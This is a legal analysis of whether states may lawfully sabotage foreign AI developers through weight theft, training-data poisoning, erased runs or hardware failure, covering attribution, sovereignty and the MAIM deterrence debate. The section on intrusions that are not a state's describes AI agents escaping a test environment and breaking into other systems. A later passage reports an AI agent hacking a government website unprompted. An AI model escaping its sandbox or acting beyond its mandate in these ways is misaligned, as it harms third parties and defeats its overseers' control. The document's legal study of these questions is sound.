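# International Law and State Cyber Operations Against Foreign AI Companies

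## The question and the rules that bear on it

No general treaty governs what states may do to one another through computer networks. Older, broader rules therefore determine whether one state may lawfully break into, disrupt or destroy the systems of a private AI developer in another country. These rules are the UN Charter's ban on force, the customary rules that protect a state's territory and political choices from outside interference, and a few exceptions that permit what those rules otherwise forbid. Governments broadly accept that the rules apply to cyber operations, but how they apply is much less settled, and AI companies are a new kind of target.

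The question became practical in March 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicted that states would stop rival AI projects by sabotage or the threat of it. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If one state built it and kept control of it, that state could dominate the others. If the state lost control, everyone would be in danger. In either case, rivals have reason to disable the project before it finishes, and a government that knows this has reason not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state should expect to lose its project if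 even one rival believes the risk is unacceptable.

They rank the possible attacks from least to most escalatory. The lowest level is espionage against the developer's staff, messages and buildings. Covert sabotage comes next, such as stealing the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), quietly damaging a training run, or making chips fail more often than they should. They cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, as the precedent. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and the deletion of code, rank above that. Physical strikes on the same sites follow, which they think are probably unnecessary. The highest level is attacks on many data centres at once or threats against assets unrelated to AI.

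Hendrycks and colleagues deny calling for any of this. In an appendix they compare their work to Cold War writing on nuclear deterrence, which analysed the threat of nuclear war without recommending one. Their denial is fair as far as actual attacks go, but the paper also gives advice, including that states could expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects so as not to need missiles.

Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and colleagues objected that threats to sabotage AI development are "unilateral and coercive". In the follow-up essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that this description fits the state seeking total dominance, and that its rivals' threats are self-defence. They add that seeking such dominance could count as an act of war, and that norms will shift to allow sabotage once governments understand the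 stakes.

These are in substance legal claims, but Hendrycks and Khoja do not argue them as law. "Coercive" and "self-defence" both have specific meanings in international law. A right of self-defence arises from an actual armed attack or, in many states' view, an imminent one, and it is far from obvious that a company's training run is either. Below, "safety-motivated sabotage" means an operation by which a state halts, delays or degrades a foreign AI project because it believes the project endangers that state or the world. That belief does not by itself make the operation lawful, even if it is sincere and correct.

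### Why the claim belongs to the state

The developer will often be a private company, which has no claim under the rules above because states owe those duties to each other. If a foreign intelligence agency wrecks a company's servers, the wronged party under international law is the state where the servers are located.

A second route is diplomatic protection, by which a state takes up an injury to one of its nationals as an injury to itself. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in *Mavrommatis* (1924) that a state doing this is asserting its own right. For companies, the International Court of Justice held in *Barcelona Traction* (1970) that the right normally lies with the state of incorporation, so Belgium could not claim for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. But diplomatic protection developed around foreigners whom a government had mistreated on its own soil,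 and it fits sabotage from abroad rather badly. A victim state would do better to rely on its own rights over its territory.

The distinction matters more for AI than for most industries because a developer may have its seat in one country and rent its computing power in another. An attack on the rented data centre then primarily wrongs the host state, and the developer's home government may have a weaker claim even though it has a stronger interest.

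The company therefore depends on a government's choice to protest, demand compensation, retaliate within limits, or say nothing. International law gives the company no way to make the government act. A government that runs similar operations against foreign companies, or doesn't want to admit how far the intruders got, may well say nothing. The company can sue in a national court, but foreign states have broad immunity there.

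### When an operation is the state's own act

*Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers usually call the Articles on State Responsibility, sets out when a state is answerable. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, drafted the articles. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes under international law.

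Good intentions do not negate either element. They could help only through a separate plea such as necessity, which has strict conditions. Under Article 3, only international law determines whether an act is wrongful, so permission under national law, such as a warrant from State A's own courts, is no defence to a claim by State B.

Breach is the subject of most of the later sections. Attribution can be dealt with now, and four articles do most of the work:

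- Article 4 covers the state's own organs, whatever their rank or function. An intelligence service or a military cyber command is the plain case.
- Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, provided that they are using that authority at the time. A contractor with statutory power to carry out intrusions would qualify.
- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Hired hackers and most ordinary contractors fall here, if they fall anywhere.
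- Article 11 covers conduct that was nobody's but the hackers' own until the state acknowledged and adopted it.

Article 8 is the hardest to apply, because "control" can mean many things. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because that would have required effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but the International Court declined to adopt it for state responsibility in 2007. So a government that orders a criminal group to erase a particular company's training run is responsible for the result. A government that supplies money and tools but lets the group choose the victim is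 probably not responsible for the break-in, although it may be responsible for the help it gave.

Adoption under Article 11 requires more than praise for the conduct. The usual example is the 1979 occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that the militants' seizure became Iran's act once the authorities had approved it and decided to prolong it.

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity, so it can be responsible for an operation that goes further than the government intended. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, applies this to cyber tools that run on AI. He argues that a state that deploys such a tool takes on responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, and he cites Stuxnet, which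 spread beyond the systems it was apparently built for. His conclusion seems right, but foreseeability is a separate question from attribution. Software is the operator's instrument, not an official or a proxy, so if the operator is an intelligence agency, Article 4 already attributes the operation to the state. Foreseeability matters afterwards, in deciding which consequences count towards a breach.

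ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, written at the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. On their account, the allies treat legal attribution as a judgement on evidence, separate from technical forensics and from political naming and shaming, and no rule obliges the accusing state to publish its evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that the threat of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace the attack, since a developer that fears losing its project does not much care who would attack it. But the victim's lawyers can do almost nothing about an untraceable attack, because even though it may well have been wrongful, they cannot show who was responsible.

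### An intrusion that is not a state's

A hypothetical case shows the limits of these rules. Suppose a private AI developer is testing the cyber abilities of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escape the test environment and break into another company's systems. No government ordered the test or knew what the agents were doing.

Whether a state is responsible for such an intrusion into a hospital or a bank depends partly on the attacker's legal status. The developer is a private company, not an organ of its home state, and running its own tests is not an exercise of governmental authority. No government instructed or directed the intrusion, and Article 11 would apply only if a government adopted it afterwards. Without such adoption, the intrusion may be a matter for prosecutors and civil courts, but it is not an internationally wrongful act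 by the developer's home state.

The answer would be different on other facts. If a defence ministry had hired the company to turn its agents on that target, Article 8 would treat the intrusion as the state's own act, and the state could not avoid responsibility by arguing that nobody expected the agents to behave as they did. If the target had been abroad and no government had been involved, the victim's state could still have complained of a breach of due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states' rights. According to ComplexDiscovery, most NATO allies regard that duty as binding in cyberspace, but Britain and the United States hold that it is not yet binding there.

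The attribution rules also protect the target. A private developer's dangerous training run is not an act of its home state merely because it happens there or because the government welcomes it. A foreign state that wants to justify sabotage as a countermeasure, meaning a response to another state's wrong, must therefore identify a wrong that the home state itself has committed.

### Where the rules come from

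The sources that lawyers cite on this subject differ in legal force. Treaties bind the states that join them, and the UN Charter, which nearly every state has joined, contains the ban on force in Article 2(4) and the right of self-defence in Article 51. Custom is equally binding but harder to establish. It requires a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits the practice. The rule against intervention is custom, and so is most of the law of state responsibility. The Commission's articles are not a treaty, but they carry weight because courts and governments treat them as a mostly accurate statement of custom.

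Customary law on cyber operations is hard to establish because states conduct them in secret. When a government breaks into a foreign network and denies it, it acts without claiming a legal right to do so. The forecast that norms will adapt to sabotage is, in legal terms, a forecast that custom will change, and covert sabotage is a poor way to change it. States would have to say openly that they may disable a foreign AI project, and enough other states would have to go along with that claim.

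Published national positions, in which governments explain how they think international law applies to cyber operations, fill part of the gap. One government's statement does not bind another, but many together are evidence of *opinio juris*, and for covert operations they are often the only public evidence. The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) describes a significant grey zone in the law that only states can authoritatively clarify, through their conduct and public statements.

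As of early 2026, 17 of the 32 NATO members had issued their own positions on how international law applies to cyber operations, according to a survey by Kasper and Veersalu reported by ComplexDiscovery. Another ten were on record only through the declaration that the Council of the European Union adopted in November 2024 on behalf of the EU and its members. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing. The total of 27 allies on record somewhat overstates how many have explained their views, since ten have only joined a common text. Kasper and Veersalu also caution that the positions vary in detail and that silence on a point is not agreement. In the best-known disagreement, NATO members are divided over whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can breach or only a principle behind other rules.

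Worldwide, only 37 states have published positions, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. That is about one in five of the UN's 193 members. Claims about what "states" think of cyber sabotage are therefore mostly claims about this minority, in which NATO members are heavily represented.

The Tallinn Manual has less authority than governments' own positions, although lawyers quote it more than almost anything else on the subject. In it, experts restate how existing law applies to cyber operations. The first edition (2013) dealt with the gravest operations, those that amount to force or take place in war, and the second (2017) added the everyday intrusions below that level. Nineteen specialists wrote the second edition under the direction of Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law. CCDCOE, the NATO centre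 that led the drafting, states on its *Tallinn Manual* page that the book gives only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state. The Manual is useful as a careful argument by people who know the field, but it does not overrule a government that has taken a different view.

A third edition is in preparation. According to the University of Reading, the centre has agreed to host the revision, again with Schmitt as director. In 2021 the centre invited outside experts to contribute. The University of Oxford's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) records a contribution on the peaceful settlement of cyber disputes but does not name the edition. Until the third edition is published, the 2017 rules are the ones to cite, and they predate most of the national positions.

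Finally, the UN cyber norms are eleven voluntary standards of state behaviour from 2015, some of which concern critical infrastructure. A state that ignores one of them breaks a political commitment, but it acts unlawfully only if a binding rule forbids the same conduct.

### Six cases

The rules are easier to judge when applied to particular acts. In each case below, State A acts against Firm B, a private AI developer in State B.

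| Case | What State A does | Immediate effect | Nearest rung on the MAIM ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies Firm B's model weights | Firm B still has everything; now State A has it too | Covert sabotage |
| 2 | Silently corrupts training data | The model turns out worse than it should, and Firm B may not know why | Covert sabotage |
| 3 | Erases a costly training run | Firm B loses the work and the money; its machines are intact | Overt sabotage |
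| 4 | Makes hardware fail | Firm B has to replace the equipment | Covert sabotage |
| 5 | Shuts down a cloud site that also serves banks and hospitals | The outage spreads to people with no part in AI | Overt sabotage |
| 6 | Strikes the site with a drone or missile | Buildings are in ruins and people may be dead | Kinetic attack |

Some assumptions hold throughout. The two states are at peace, and State B has not consented to the operation. State A uses its own intelligence service or armed forces, so their conduct is attributable to it under Article 4. Firm B has its seat and servers in State B, which does not direct its research. State A honestly believes that the project is dangerous. Two or three of these assumptions would probably not hold in a real incident, especially the one about attribution, but keeping them fixed makes the legal analysis depend on the effects of each operation.

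The last column of the table does not climb steadily because Hendrycks and colleagues order the lower part of their ladder largely by how visible an attack is, whereas the legal rules on force depend mainly on its effects. A government that used the ladder as a scale of legal risk would therefore misjudge some cases. Case 4 ruins equipment but is listed among the covert measures, below case 3, in which a training run is erased without physical damage. Many lawyers would reverse that order. The ladder also counts the theft of weights in case 1 as sabotage, but Firm B loses no data and no machine stops working, so an international lawyer would consider it much more like espionage, which international law does not prohibit as such.

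Case 5 is included because AI developers often share their infrastructure. As in case 3, State A wants to stop a training run, but here the hospital uses the same infrastructure as the developer.

Attacks like the one in Case 6 have already happened in wartime. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) discusses the legal questions raised by Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres. Because Russia and Ukraine were already at war, the law of armed conflict governs which buildings each may hit. State A is at peace, so it first needs a lawful ground for using force at all.

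## Sovereignty: whether breaking into a company's systems wrongs its state

When State A breaks into Firm B's systems, State B's broadest possible complaint is that the break-in violated its sovereignty. Schmitt and Vihul (2017), in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, point out that cyber operations seldom reach the thresholds for intervention or force, so sovereignty is the only rule the vast majority of them might violate. If a break-in stays below those thresholds and does not violate sovereignty either, it is probably lawful, however much it harms Firm B.

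The classic definition comes from the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928. The arbitrator, Max Huber, described sovereignty as independence, meaning a state's exclusive right to exercise the functions of a state in its own territory. Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition applies this to cyber operations: "A State must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State." The rule does not specify which operations violate sovereignty. According to its commentary, an operation can do so by infringing the target state's territorial integrity, or by interfering with or usurping its "inherently governmental functions".

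### What counts as a violation

The Manual's experts agreed that the most damaging remote operations violate the territorial integrity of the state where the harm occurs. These are operations that injure people, physically damage property, or leave equipment unable to work until somebody repairs or replaces it. Schmitt and Vihul give the example of a server park, which stops working whether an attacker demolishes it or permanently disables its systems from abroad.

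The experts disagreed about operations below that level. Some wanted to include operations that force the owner to reinstall the operating system or other software, but others did not accept this. The group also had no common view on operations that cause neither physical consequences nor a loss of functionality. These disagreements matter a good deal for AI because much of what a developer owns is data, such as the training set, the finished weights and the half-trained model.

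The territorial ground applies to companies' computers as well as the government's. Schmitt and Vihul note in a longer essay, *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), that State B has sovereignty over both if they are on its territory. They count the 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures as a violation of American sovereignty, if a state was behind it. The American government blamed North Korea, and President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" and promised a proportionate response. Moynihan (2019), in *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks*, observes that this left the nature of the legal breach unclear.

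Ownership matters much more when State B complains of interference with its governmental functions. The usual examples are elections, tax collection, diplomacy, social services and national defence, and a company training a commercial model performs none of these. State B has a stronger claim if a public body depends on the company. If the tax authority runs on Firm B's model, disabling the model could interfere with tax collection even though no machine breaks. But State B would have to identify a public function that was disrupted, which is difficult when the model is still in training and nobody uses it yet.

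Usurpation depends on what State A does rather than on Firm B's purpose. The standard example is a police operation against criminals' servers in another state without that state's consent. According to *France, Cyber Operations and Sovereignty* (Kenny, 2021), the Tallinn Manual treats this as a violation of sovereignty because only the local government may enforce the law there.

Safety-motivated sabotage can look rather similar. Suppose State A announces that it stopped Firm B's training run because the run exceeded a safe size. Deciding what companies in State B may train, and stopping those that disobey, is a job for State B's own regulators. Safety is the public justification most likely to win sympathy for the sabotage, but the more State A presents its operation as enforcement of a safety standard, the easier it could become for State B to allege usurpation without having to prove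 damage. This argument extends the police example and is not a settled reading of Rule 4.

### The dispute of 2017

Lawyers close to the American military objected to Rule 4 almost at once. Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, and Robert Taylor, a former senior lawyer at the Department of Defense, argued that sovereignty is only a principle from which states have derived particular prohibitions, above all those on force and coercive intervention. In their view, an operation that breaks none of those prohibitions is lawful.

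Corn and Taylor cited espionage as part of their evidence. States have long sent agents into each other's territory, and the usual consequences are expulsions and criminal trials. They also compared the rules for air, sea and space. A foreign aircraft needs permission to enter national airspace, a foreign ship may often cross territorial waters without it, and satellites pass freely over every country. Corn and Taylor inferred that no single rule of sovereignty applies everywhere, and that states must still work out how the principle applies to cyberspace. They also worried that Rule 4 would stop the United States from spying and from disrupting terrorists' online infrastructure in third countries.

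Schmitt and Vihul replied that the differences between air, sea and space are exceptions to a general rule. Ships may cross territorial waters because states agreed to let them, and space is open because a treaty made it so. They also cited *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which the International Court of Justice held that British minesweeping in Albanian waters violated Albania's sovereignty, without holding that it was unlawful force or intervention. When a Russian military aircraft briefly crosses a corner of Estonia, states call it a violation, but not force or coercion. The Department of Defense itself had written in 1999 that an unauthorised electronic intrusion might well come to be regarded as a violation too.

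Schmitt and Vihul answered that if the United States can claim an exception for terrorism, so can every other state, using its own definition of a terrorist. Likewise, if one government may enter foreign networks because it thinks an AI project is dangerous, so may every other government, and they will not agree on which projects are dangerous.

Schmitt and Vihul's argument that a rule exists is the stronger one. Corn and Taylor's comparison is still somewhat persuasive on a narrower point, because the Court's cases involved ships, troops and digging on another state's territory, and a remote login is not much like any of these. The Tallinn group partly conceded this by requiring effects of some kind. Since then, most of the disagreement has been about what effects are enough.

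### Where governments stand

*Scenario 23* in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of hypothetical cases and national positions, lists sixteen states that accept sovereignty as a rule of international law, including Brazil, Germany, Iran and Japan. It names only the United Kingdom as rejecting the rule outright. The sixteen disagree on how much harm a violation requires. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, attributes the split to self-interest, because a rule that protects a state's own networks also limits what its agencies may do in foreign networks.

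France takes the strict view, which its supporters call pure sovereignty. According to the *National position of France* (2019), issued by the defence ministry, a state breaches French sovereignty if it carries out any cyberattack on French digital systems or produces any effects on French territory by digital means. The ministry's definition of a cyberattack, as Kenny reports it, includes deliberate action intended to compromise the confidentiality of data. Secretly copying data therefore counts as a cyberattack, even if the original is unchanged.

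The African Union adopted the same view on behalf of its 55 members. Its *Common position of the African Union* (2024) treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure in another state as unlawful, with no minimum level of harm. The Union reasons that states differ so much in technical ability that, in practice, only the strongest could use a licence for harmless intrusions, and they could abuse it. Iran has also argued that unlawful intrusion into public or private systems may breach sovereignty.

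The effects-based view has more support in the West. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have expressly endorsed the Tallinn test, according to the Toolkit, and the Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland follow it to some extent. Germany's 2021 paper does not count negligible physical effects, or functional impairments below a certain threshold, as violations of sovereignty. The Dutch government admits that the exact boundaries are not yet settled. Kurosaki also places Japan in this group and notes that its new active cyberdefence programme, which authorises "remote access and neutralization measures", relies on the freedom this view leaves.

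Austria's position is less clear. The *National position of Austria* (2024) gives the example of a state spying on another state's foreign ministry, which then has to shut down its entire network and set up a temporary replacement. Austria calls this a violation, even though the outage is caused by the clean-up rather than the spying. Kurosaki reads the Austrian paper as extending the strict view to industrial espionage, such as a break-in at a chip manufacturer, which would closely resemble a break-in at an AI developer. But according to a commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, it is unclear whether Austria would condemn every intrusion that does no damage.

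Britain denies that there is a cyber-specific rule against violating territorial sovereignty. Successive attorneys general said so in 2018 and 2022, and the government relies instead on a broad reading of the ban on intervention. Kurosaki links this position to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, whose non-destructive intrusions abroad could be challenged under such a rule. Yet in 2018 Britain accused Russian military intelligence of cyberattacks "in flagrant violation of international law", and Kenny, drawing on work by Jeffrey Biller and Schmitt, asks which rule Russia could have violated if not sovereignty.

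The United States has said different things at different times. According to Terry's *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, State Department lawyers under President Obama accepted sovereignty as a separate rule. In 2020 the Defense Department's general counsel said that the department's position had some similarities with Britain's. In its 2021 national position, the government acknowledged that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances" but did not commit itself to the rule. Terry counts the United States among the supporters of an effects threshold. Kurosaki calls it uncommitted, which seems the safer description.

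China and Russia, two of the states that invoke sovereignty most loudly, are also among those that other governments most often accuse of violating it. American officials suspected China of the 2015 theft of background-investigation records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. British and American authorities attributed the SolarWinds intrusion to Russia's foreign intelligence service. China and Russia deny the accusations.

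Terry infers that China and Russia hold the strict view, because both objected to a clause in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime that lets one state, in specific circumstances, access data in another without that state's consent. This is thin evidence, since a government can object to a treaty giving foreign investigators such powers and still believe that espionage is lawful.

Kurosaki argues that the rule survives even though states' conduct doesn't match their words. He relies on *Nicaragua*, where the International Court of Justice reasoned that a breach undermines a customary rule only if the state claims a right to act as it did. That is correct, but it applies only if the rule already exists. A government would also deny its espionage if espionage were lawful but embarrassing, so the denials are weak evidence of what China and Russia think the law is.

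### Four operations against an AI developer

The closest worked example is the Toolkit's scenario on vaccine research. During a pandemic, one state's intelligence service copies eight months of research and clinical-trial data from a neighbour's largest state-run hospital. It also knocks out the hospital's website for two days, so people cannot find out where to get tested or see their results.

The Toolkit concludes that the copying probably did not violate the neighbour's sovereignty, because the hospital's systems suffered no damage, its researchers still had accurate data, and the government could manage the pandemic as before. It finds that the attack on the website did violate sovereignty, because the attack interfered with the government's response to the pandemic and probably helped the virus to spread. However, the Toolkit cautions that the victim would have to prove the link to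 any physical harm.

**Copying the weights (Case 1)** resembles the theft of the vaccine data, but State B has a weaker claim than the hospital's government, since Firm B is private and manages no public emergency. Kurosaki objects that the stolen personnel records were only information about American capabilities, whereas weights are the capability itself, and whoever has them can remove the safeguards. But the effects-based test concerns what happened to the victim's systems, and Firm B's systems work as they did before. Under that test, the copying is probably not a violation unless Firm B has to shut everything down to remove the intruder, as in the Austrian example.

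State B gains little by calling the operation economic espionage. The G20 countries declared in 2015 that no state should steal intellectual property to give companies a competitive advantage, and China and the United States made a similar commitment to each other, but the Toolkit concludes that customary law does not prohibit such theft. State A arguably keeps even the G20 commitment if it copies the weights only to find out how dangerous the model is, but it breaks that commitment if it passes them to its own AI industry.

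**Case 2, corrupting the training data.** Under the strict view, the operation violates State B's sovereignty as soon as the attacker gains access. The effects-based view is harder to apply because the servers run perfectly but produce a bad model. Kurosaki accepts that the model could be called functionally impaired from the start, but nobody can demonstrate the impairment until it appears, which may take months or years. State B might therefore have a claim that it cannot prove, or does not know about, until long after the operation.

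**Case 3, erasing the training run.** The Toolkit says that if the intrusion in its scenario had spoiled the clinical trial and forced it to start again, the delay might shift the analysis towards a violation. Erasing a training run is similar, as Firm B has to repeat the work. The comparison is imperfect because the trial was part of a government's vaccine effort, while the training run belongs to a business. State B also cannot show that any machine needs repair, so it has to argue that losing data is itself a loss of functionality. That argument is reasonable, but the Tallinn experts did not agree on it.

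**Case 4, making hardware fail.** Because Firm B has to replace equipment, State A has violated State B's sovereignty on both the strict and effects-based views. The violation is still unlawful if it is done secretly, though it is harder to prove.

| Case | Strict view (France, African Union) | Effects-based view (Canada, Germany, Netherlands) | British view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights copied | Violation | Probably no violation | No violation of sovereignty |
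| 2. Training data corrupted | Violation | Disputed, and hard to prove before the model misbehaves | No violation of sovereignty |
| 3. Training run erased | Violation | Disputed, but easier to prove than corrupted data | No violation of sovereignty |
| 4. Hardware ruined | Violation | Violation | No violation of sovereignty, though perhaps of another rule |

Under the British view, State B would have to show coercive intervention or force in every case. The 2021 American statement is too vague to establish what State B would have to show.

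### States that want protection they have argued against

Kurosaki is a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan and chairs a study group for the Japanese defence ministry. His main argument is that the governments on the right-hand side of that table kept the threshold high, or denied the rule, in order to protect their own operations abroad, and that they now own AI assets that need the protection they resisted.

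He cites American and British policies to show how much both governments value those assets. The Biden administration put export controls on advanced model weights on national security grounds, although the government rescinded the rule in May 2025. In June 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems. Britain describes its AI computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets". Both countries signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 24 signatories, and so committed to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control".

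None of these texts provides a legal claim if someone copies the weights anyway. The effects-based view doesn't cover copying. Kurosaki argues that Britain's broad reading of intervention doesn't either, because the theft does not force any government to change its decisions. A state that cannot identify a legal wrong cannot take countermeasures, though it can still impose sanctions, expel diplomats and indict the hackers, as the United States has done for a decade. Kurosaki responds that these measures punish the theft after the fact and do not give allies a shared legal finding on which to act together.

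This seems right for copied weights but somewhat overstated for the other operations. A state that judges violations of sovereignty by their effects has a clear claim over ruined hardware and an arguable one over an erased training run, and Kurosaki himself describes the protection for corrupted data as late rather than absent. The American and British situations also differ, because the United States has never firmly rejected the rule and could adopt it in its next statement, whereas Britain would have to reverse a position it has repeated for years.

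The strict view would also have a drawback for a government that fears foreign AI projects. It would outlaw not only sabotage but also secretly looking inside a foreign developer's systems to see whether the project is dangerous. A government that gave up such espionage would know less about its rivals' projects and might be more inclined to assume the worst. Kurosaki argues only that Washington can't put off the choice much longer, and doesn't urge it to adopt the strict view.

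### Whether custom is moving towards the strict view

Kurosaki claims that customary law appears to be moving towards pure sovereignty, and that AI may speed this up. If he is right, copying model weights will become unlawful for all states, including those that never accepted this strict view of sovereignty, unless they have persistently objected to it.

Terry makes the strongest legal case for the strict view, which he thinks is already the law. A foreign aircraft that flies over a country without permission violates its sovereignty even if it harms nothing. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, American officials called it a clear violation of sovereignty without alleging any damage. Terry argues that unauthorised access to a server is likewise an exercise of state power on foreign soil, and one for which the local police would often need a court order. On this argument,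 supporters of an effects threshold must prove that states have created an exception for cyberspace, and they cannot do so because governments are so divided.

Much depends on whether remote access resembles an overflight. The balloon was physically in American airspace, whereas an operator who copies files from a desk in State A sends only signals across the border, and signals cross it lawfully all the time. For this reason, Schmitt and Vihul regard remote espionage as a less severe incursion, and hold that it breaches sovereignty only through its method or effects. Moynihan concluded in 2019 that it was unclear whether every unauthorised intrusion violates sovereignty, and that customary law did not yet reflect limits based on effects.

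The national positions published since then do not settle the matter in Kurosaki's favour. The African Union's text adds 55 states to the strict side, but as a single common statement. Kenya is the only African state with its own paper in the list of positions that accompanies the Toolkit's scenario. A common text is evidence of *opinio juris*, but it reveals less about each government's reasoning than 55 separate papers would. On the other side, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands have explained their threshold in some detail and show no sign of dropping it. Kurosaki also accepts that states do not make custom by majority vote.

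A further difficulty is that French practice conflicts with France's own position on sovereignty. Kenny describes two operations by French gendarmes. In 2020 they used the server of EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, to extract data from more than 60,000 devices in at least 120 states. In the other operation, announced twelve days before France published its position, they disabled malicious software on 850,000 infected computers in 140 states by altering it. Both operations appear to have gone ahead without the consent of the states concerned, and both would violate sovereignty on France's definition. The gendarmerie announced the second operation itself, so France cannot rely on Kurosaki's defence of China and Russia, that a state which denies its conduct does not challenge the rule.

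The main objection remains that international law, as lawyers have traditionally read it, does not regulate peacetime spying as such. The Tallinn Manual agrees but adds that the methods used may be unlawful. State practice overwhelmingly supports spying, since most states have an interest in it. But *opinio juris*, the belief that the practice is lawful, is largely missing. States make it a crime for others to spy on them, and Schmitt and Vihul quote Quincy Wright's 1962 remark that states spy with "a sense of wrong". This makes it hard to show that custom gives states a right to spy.

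It is about as hard to show that custom forbids remote spying. Governments that believed copying files violated their sovereignty would probably say so when it happened to them on a large scale. After the personnel records were stolen, a former head of the CIA and the NSA called the operation "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks this response would be harder to justify if model weights were stolen. He may be right, but the American order of 2026 and the Pax Silica declaration do not state that copying weights is unlawful, and he concedes that domestic legislation is not in itself *opinio juris*. His claim that AI will change the law is a forecast. A much stronger sign of that change would be a formal statement from a government with a large AI industry that stealing weights violates its sovereignty.

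Support for the strict view has grown, but it has not displaced the effects-based view, so copying Firm B's weights is not clearly unlawful under general custom. State A's own stated position could still matter. If it has declared that any unauthorised access is unlawful, State B can cite that declaration against it, and State A would struggle to defend a lower standard for its own intelligence service.

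### Servers in a third state

Suppose Firm B trains a model on computers it rents in State C, and State A erases the training run. State C has the main territorial claim, but it may not care much, because it has lost little beyond some of a data centre's business.

State B has a territorial claim of its own only if the operation had effects on its territory. Under the African Union's position, an operation on infrastructure in one state may also breach the sovereignty of a third state if it causes effects there, such as lost or impaired functionality. France's formula is wider, covering "any effects" on its territory, and might include engineers in State B being unable to open their own model. The effects-based view helps State B less, because every computer in State B still works and its company's loss was abroad. If State A only copied the weights from State C, even the French formula would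 cover little in State B.

State B would have a stronger claim if its own government depended on the model. The wrong would then be the interference with public functions, and the location of the servers does not seem to matter for that, though this point is less settled than the territorial one.

State C could also consent to the operation, which would then not violate its sovereignty, or close the site under its own law. State B's only remaining claim would be diplomatic protection, which requires it to show that State C or State A mistreated its company. For a government that wants to stop a foreign AI project, persuading the country that hosts the servers is legally much safer than breaking in. This option exists only when the developer uses servers outside its own country.

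### Operations that spread

State A may also reach systems it did not target. Kurosaki cites research that found $60 would have been enough to corrupt parts of the data used to train major AI models. If State A corrupts a public dataset to spoil Firm B's model, developers in ten other countries may train on the same data. The legal question is then whether State A can violate those countries' sovereignty by accident.

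An unintended effect can probably violate sovereignty. Rule 4 does not mention intent, and the International Law Commission's articles do not generally require it, but leave the question to each particular rule. Intervention is different, because the Toolkit treats intent as part of coercion. Schmitt and Vihul draw a similar contrast, at least for interference with governmental functions, which they say can violate sovereignty without coercive intent. The French ministry defines a "cyberattack" as deliberate, but its separate clause on "any effects" has no such condition, so that clause could cover a spill-over that State A did not want.

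Even without an intent requirement, each of the ten states would have a claim on the effects-based view only if it could show damage or a loss of functionality, and it is disputed whether a slightly worse model is enough. Whether intent is required matters most when accidental damage is serious, as when an operation aimed at one developer ruins equipment in a neighbouring country. If it is not required, State A would have violated the neighbour's sovereignty even if it had tried to prevent the spread.

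AI-run cyber operations make the question harder. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem asks whether breaching that obligation requires intent or another mental element. In her example, a state uses an AI model to defend its networks, and the model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. She points to recent incidents in which companies' agents did something similar, including an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to. She also considers what follows from designating AI systems as critical infrastructure.

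A good reason not to require intent in her example is that states would have less reason to supervise their software if they could escape responsibility whenever nobody intended or foresaw what it did. The least predictable systems would also carry the smallest legal risk. The objection is that, without an intent requirement, a state would answer for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. International law already covers some such cases through the narrow plea of force majeure, which applies to irresistible forces and unforeseen events beyond a state's control. A state that chose to release an autonomous system into networks connected to everyone else's would struggle to rely on that plea.

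## Non-intervention: whether sabotage counts as coercion

State B may also complain that State A has intervened in its affairs. No government disputes that customary law prohibits intervention, so State B avoids the argument over whether sovereignty is a rule. An intervention also carries more stigma than a violation of sovereignty, though less than unlawful force. However, State B must prove more than it would to show a violation of sovereignty.

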